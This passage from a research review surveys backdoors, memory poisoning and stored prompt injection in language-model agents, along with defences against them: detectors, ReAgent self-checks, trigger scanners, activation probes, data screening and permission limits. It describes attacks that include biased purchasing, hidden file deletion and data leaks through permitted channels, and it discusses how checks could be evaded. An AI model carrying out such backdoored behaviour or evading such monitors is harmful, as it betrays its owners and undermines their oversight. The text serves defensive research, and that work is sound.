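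The false-alarm rate is high, at 13% (12 of 92 harmless steps), but the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. An early mistake may also lead to later ones, because DASGuard treats workspace text as clean unless it overlaps with something already flagged. Tan and colleagues have not tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Backdoor or stored prompt injection?

Researchers disagree about what to call these attacks. Tan and colleagues use "trojan" because the attacker installs hidden behaviour that a later event triggers, and Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack for much the same reason. Yang and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a prompt injection that persists after the session in which it arrived, and they cite work that calls it "stored prompt injection". Matsuoka reserves "model-weight backdoor" for changes to the model but accepts terms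 such as "contextual backdoor" for memory, as long as they make clear where the hidden behaviour is.

BadSkill is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, because the attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger, although that model isn't the agent's main one. AgentPoison also fits the definition fairly well if the "policy" includes the database, since the harmful records stay unused until a rare trigger retrieves them. The invoice example fits poorly because it affects every invoice, and "stored prompt injection" describes it better.

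Calling an attack a prompt injection or a backdoor can lead a defender to look in the wrong place. A defender who expects a prompt injection will search incoming text for instructions. This could catch the invoice email, but would probably miss AgentPoison's driving records, which contain no instruction. If the defender expects a backdoor, they may test or replace the language model, which would leave a poisoned memory untouched.

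An ordinary prompt injection is usually still in the agent's context when it causes harm, but a stored one may have arrived weeks earlier. To investigate it, the defender needs a history of what entered memory and from where. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records of known origin and restoring startup settings from signed copies. For a malicious skill, he recommends rebuilding the software environment and changing every password or key the agent could reach.

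### Incidents outside the laboratory

Malicious skills and packages have appeared outside research. Matsuoka's evidence includes malicious skills in public collections and malicious model packages. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency stealer found in 34 packages across three public software registries. They also cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit.

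These cases don't show that attackers are using learned backdoors, because a malicious package can steal data with ordinary code that doesn't depend on a model's output.

Matsuoka's main examples of backdoors in an agent's weights are models that researchers poisoned deliberately. His summary of real incidents includes package worms and changes to agents' stored state, but no confirmed backdoor in the weights of a deployed agent. This doesn't rule one out. He points out that a weight backdoor, a poisoned memory and a malicious skill can all leave the same record of tool calls, so an owner who discovers a leak may never learn which of them caused it.

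## Detecting and containing backdoors in language-model agents, 2024–2026

An owner who suspects a backdoor in an agent's language model can try to detect it or limit the harm the agent can do. Early attempts at detection went badly. Yang and colleagues trained a shopping agent to favour Adidas sneakers, and tested DAN, a detector designed for text classifiers, on their own backdoors. DAN measures how far a model's internal activity is from its activity on clean examples. They applied it to the thoughts the agent wrote before each action, and set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean runs.

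The AUROC, also called the AUC, is the probability that DAN scores a triggered run higher than a clean one. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered runs that pass as clean. The ranges in the table cover two ways of summarising the model's activity.

| Where the trigger appears | Defender knows the step | AUROC | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No | 74% | 95–96% |
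| User's request | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Tool result | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| Tool result | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

A detector that flagged 5% of runs at random would miss 95% of the triggered ones, so DAN was mostly no better than guessing at this threshold. This is compatible with its AUROC of 74%, because triggered runs scored somewhat higher on average, but seldom higher than the most unusual 5% of clean runs.

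Yang and colleagues explain that the malicious part is a short phrase in a long thought, and that a defender doesn't know which step it will appear in. Triggers in tool results are probably harder to detect because they change the agent's behaviour less. A trigger in the request changes the agent's first search, while one in the search results changes only which product it chooses, and a clean agent might have chosen the same one. The search-results backdoor also worked in only 78% of test runs, so some of the runs DAN missed may have contained nothing unusual.

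Feng and colleagues had similar trouble using the probabilities of the words the agent produced to tell clean runs from backdoored ones. The 2026 survey *LLM agents security duality* still describes defences designed for agents as scarce.

### Comparing thoughts, actions and requests

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, present ReAgent, which uses the agent's own language model to look for contradictions:

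1. At each step, the model compares the agent's thought with its action and reports anything in the action that the thought does not explain.
2. After the task, the model reads all the thoughts and guesses what the user asked for.
3. The model compares this guess with the real request and reports any addition.

In one example, a user asks how often the word "error" appears in a text file. The agent reasons that it needs to check the file's contents, but its command displays the file and then deletes every text file in the parent directory. The first check flags the deletion because it is not in the agent's thought. If the attacker had also poisoned the thought to include the deletion, the thought and action would match, but the model's guess at the request would include a deletion the user never asked for.

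The table gives the range across agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. SelfCheckGPT, which generates several responses and checks whether they agree, was the best of the three alternatives in most tests.

| Task | What the attacker poisons | Attacks missed by ReAgent | Attacks missed by SelfCheckGPT | ReAgent's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Actions only | 24–47% | 78–84% | 3–6% |
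| Operating system | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 52–67% | 4–5% |
| Database | Actions only | 2–33% | 88–94% | 5–10% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 89–94% | 6–8% |
| Web shopping | Actions only | 10–48% | 82–90% | 12–22% |
| Web shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 88–94% | 16–24% |

Averaged over the three models, ReAgent missed fewer attacks in every task when the attacker poisoned the agent's thoughts as well. With GPT-4o on the operating-system task, it missed 12% of attacks and raised false alarms in 6% of harmless runs. By contrast, after a backdoored database agent was retrained on 3,000 ordinary conversations, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time.

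These checks make the agent slower and more expensive to run. A ten-step task needs 12 extra calls to the model, one for each step and two at the end. Li and colleagues call the method lightweight but give no running times.

The checks may also come too late. The second and third steps happen only after the task, when the files are already gone. The first check prevents harm only if the system holds each command until the check is complete, but in the published example the agent carries on after the alarm.

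A more serious weakness is that the compromised model inspects itself. Li and colleagues assume that it can still analyse its own behaviour, but they did not test an attacker who trains the model to approve malicious actions during the checks. A separate, trusted model would make this attack much harder.

The shopping results also need caution. In one supposedly successful detection, the user asks for Stan Smith sneakers and ReAgent flags the word "Adidas". But Stan Smith is an Adidas shoe, so a clean agent would have chosen the same brand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the malicious action fits the request.

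### Searching a model for its trigger

A defender could instead look for the trigger before using the model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, however, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples:

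1. The defender gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The outputs often include poisoned training examples with the trigger.
2. The defender finds strings that recur across these outputs.
3. The defender adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.

The score combines three signs. A trigger makes the model's output less varied and very different from its normal output, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it. If a candidate trigger of $X$ tokens comes before a prompt, for a total of $N$ tokens, the attention part of the score is

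$$L_{attn} = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$ and $\beta$ is a weight. A low value means that the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

A defender doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words can activate a backdoor and that their position in the prompt hardly matters.

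According to Matsuoka, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. AI News reports that the scanner also recovered working triggers for most models trained to write insecure code, but is designed for fixed triggers. It may therefore miss triggers that depend on context.

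The method also fails if the model has not memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 outputs from one of their own backdoored models, and only one touched on the backdoor.

An agent's owner may know which action to worry about, such as a command that deletes a database, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They adjusted the model's internal activity until it produced the action, then interpreted the adjustment. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

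### Probing a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour. But the defender needs prompts that activate the backdoor, so a probe is better suited to monitoring a running agent than to checking a model before use.

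*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments in which triggers made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features almost perfectly predicted whether a prompt contained a trigger, but suppressing the behaviour sometimes required changing different features. Finding features that detect a backdoor therefore does not necessarily show how to remove it. The researchers also knew the triggers, which a defender normally would not.

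Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but has no examples of the backdoor. For a new prompt $x$, the defender measures the remaining difference:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{copy}(x) - h_l^{suspect}(x)\right\rVert_2$$

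where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the defender can read the top results for clues.

The tests used 518 groups of ten prompts and mostly models with about 7 billion parameters. One variant of the score compares only the direction of the activity. With this variant, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for relevance across eight backdoors, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while a random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02. An attacker who trained the suspect model to stay close to the public one could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

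These results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers added a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. A defender whose collection lacked such groups might find nothing useful in the top results. A clean model also has ten highest-scoring groups, so someone still has to judge whether a model's top groups are suspicious.

None of these studies tested agents that use tools. An agent may read thousands of words of tool results before it reaches a trigger, and the methods may work less well in such long contexts.

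### Screening the training data

Yang and colleagues suggest checking recorded runs before training on them. This is practical for small datasets. Their strongest attack poisoned 12.5% of the shopping runs, so a reviewer who read 20 at random would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one poisoned run, but would still have to recognize that buying Adidas sneakers was suspicious.

Pretraining data is much harder to screen. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch almost all of the poison, because a small amount can be enough. Their main experiments used 500,000 poisoned documents. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave 5,000, and 2,500 still had a weak effect. The documents also give a filter little to detect, because they are ordinary prose.

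Filters that look for odd words in an agent's input can miss triggers that are ordinary words. Li and colleagues tested ONION, which ranks words by how much they disrupt a sentence. It always ranked an artificial trigger first, but ranked ordinary triggers such as "update" about 22nd on average.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control the agent's actions. Under least privilege, the owner grants the agent only the permissions its task requires. Isolation keeps the agent in an environment separate from other files and networks. The owner can also require a person to approve risky commands.

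These limits apply to every action, so they work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. If a customer-service agent can contact only the company's own servers, it cannot send a customer's address directly to an attacker's server, whether a phrase, a date or a poisoned memory activated the backdoor. DASGuard, by comparison, has to trace where an instruction came from.

Matsuoka writes the conditions for a data leak as

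$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

A backdoored agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, encounters the trigger, has the authority to act and has a permitted way to send data out, and if the attacker can receive that data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. The owner may be unable to control the trigger, but can restrict the agent's access, authority and outgoing connections.

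Software outside the model has to enforce limits on the agent, since a backdoored model may ignore a rule in its prompt. Owners also have to turn these limits on. Matsuoka points out that OpenClaw's isolated environment is off by default, according to its documentation.

He compares several ways of deploying the same compromised model. A chatbot without tools can write misleading text but cannot delete anything. An agent in an isolated workspace can destroy only that workspace, which the owner can restore from a saved copy. Many agents that share memory, messages and powerful credentials can cause damage across the whole organisation. This comparison is persuasive but theoretical. Hu and colleagues did not test such limits on their backdoored agents either.

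Permissions also have to be narrow. If a user asks an agent to delete one file, permission to delete anything in the directory would let a backdoor delete the rest. Approvals can also be too broad. If a person approves a command that downloads and runs a harmless script, an attacker could replace the script before it runs, so the approval should apply to the script's exact contents as well as its address.

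Limits on an agent's actions cannot prevent harm done entirely through permitted ones. An agent could leak text through an approved translation service or hide information in ordinary output. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about coding agents that insert subtle security flaws. Writing a flawed line of code requires the same permission as writing a correct one, so the owner has to review and test the code.

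A permitted purchase is even harder to judge on its own, because the user may receive good sneakers. Yang and colleagues' backdoored agent chose Adidas far more often than the clean one, a pattern that becomes clearer over many purchases. An owner who compared the brands of a few dozen purchases would probably notice it, but would first have to think of checking brands.
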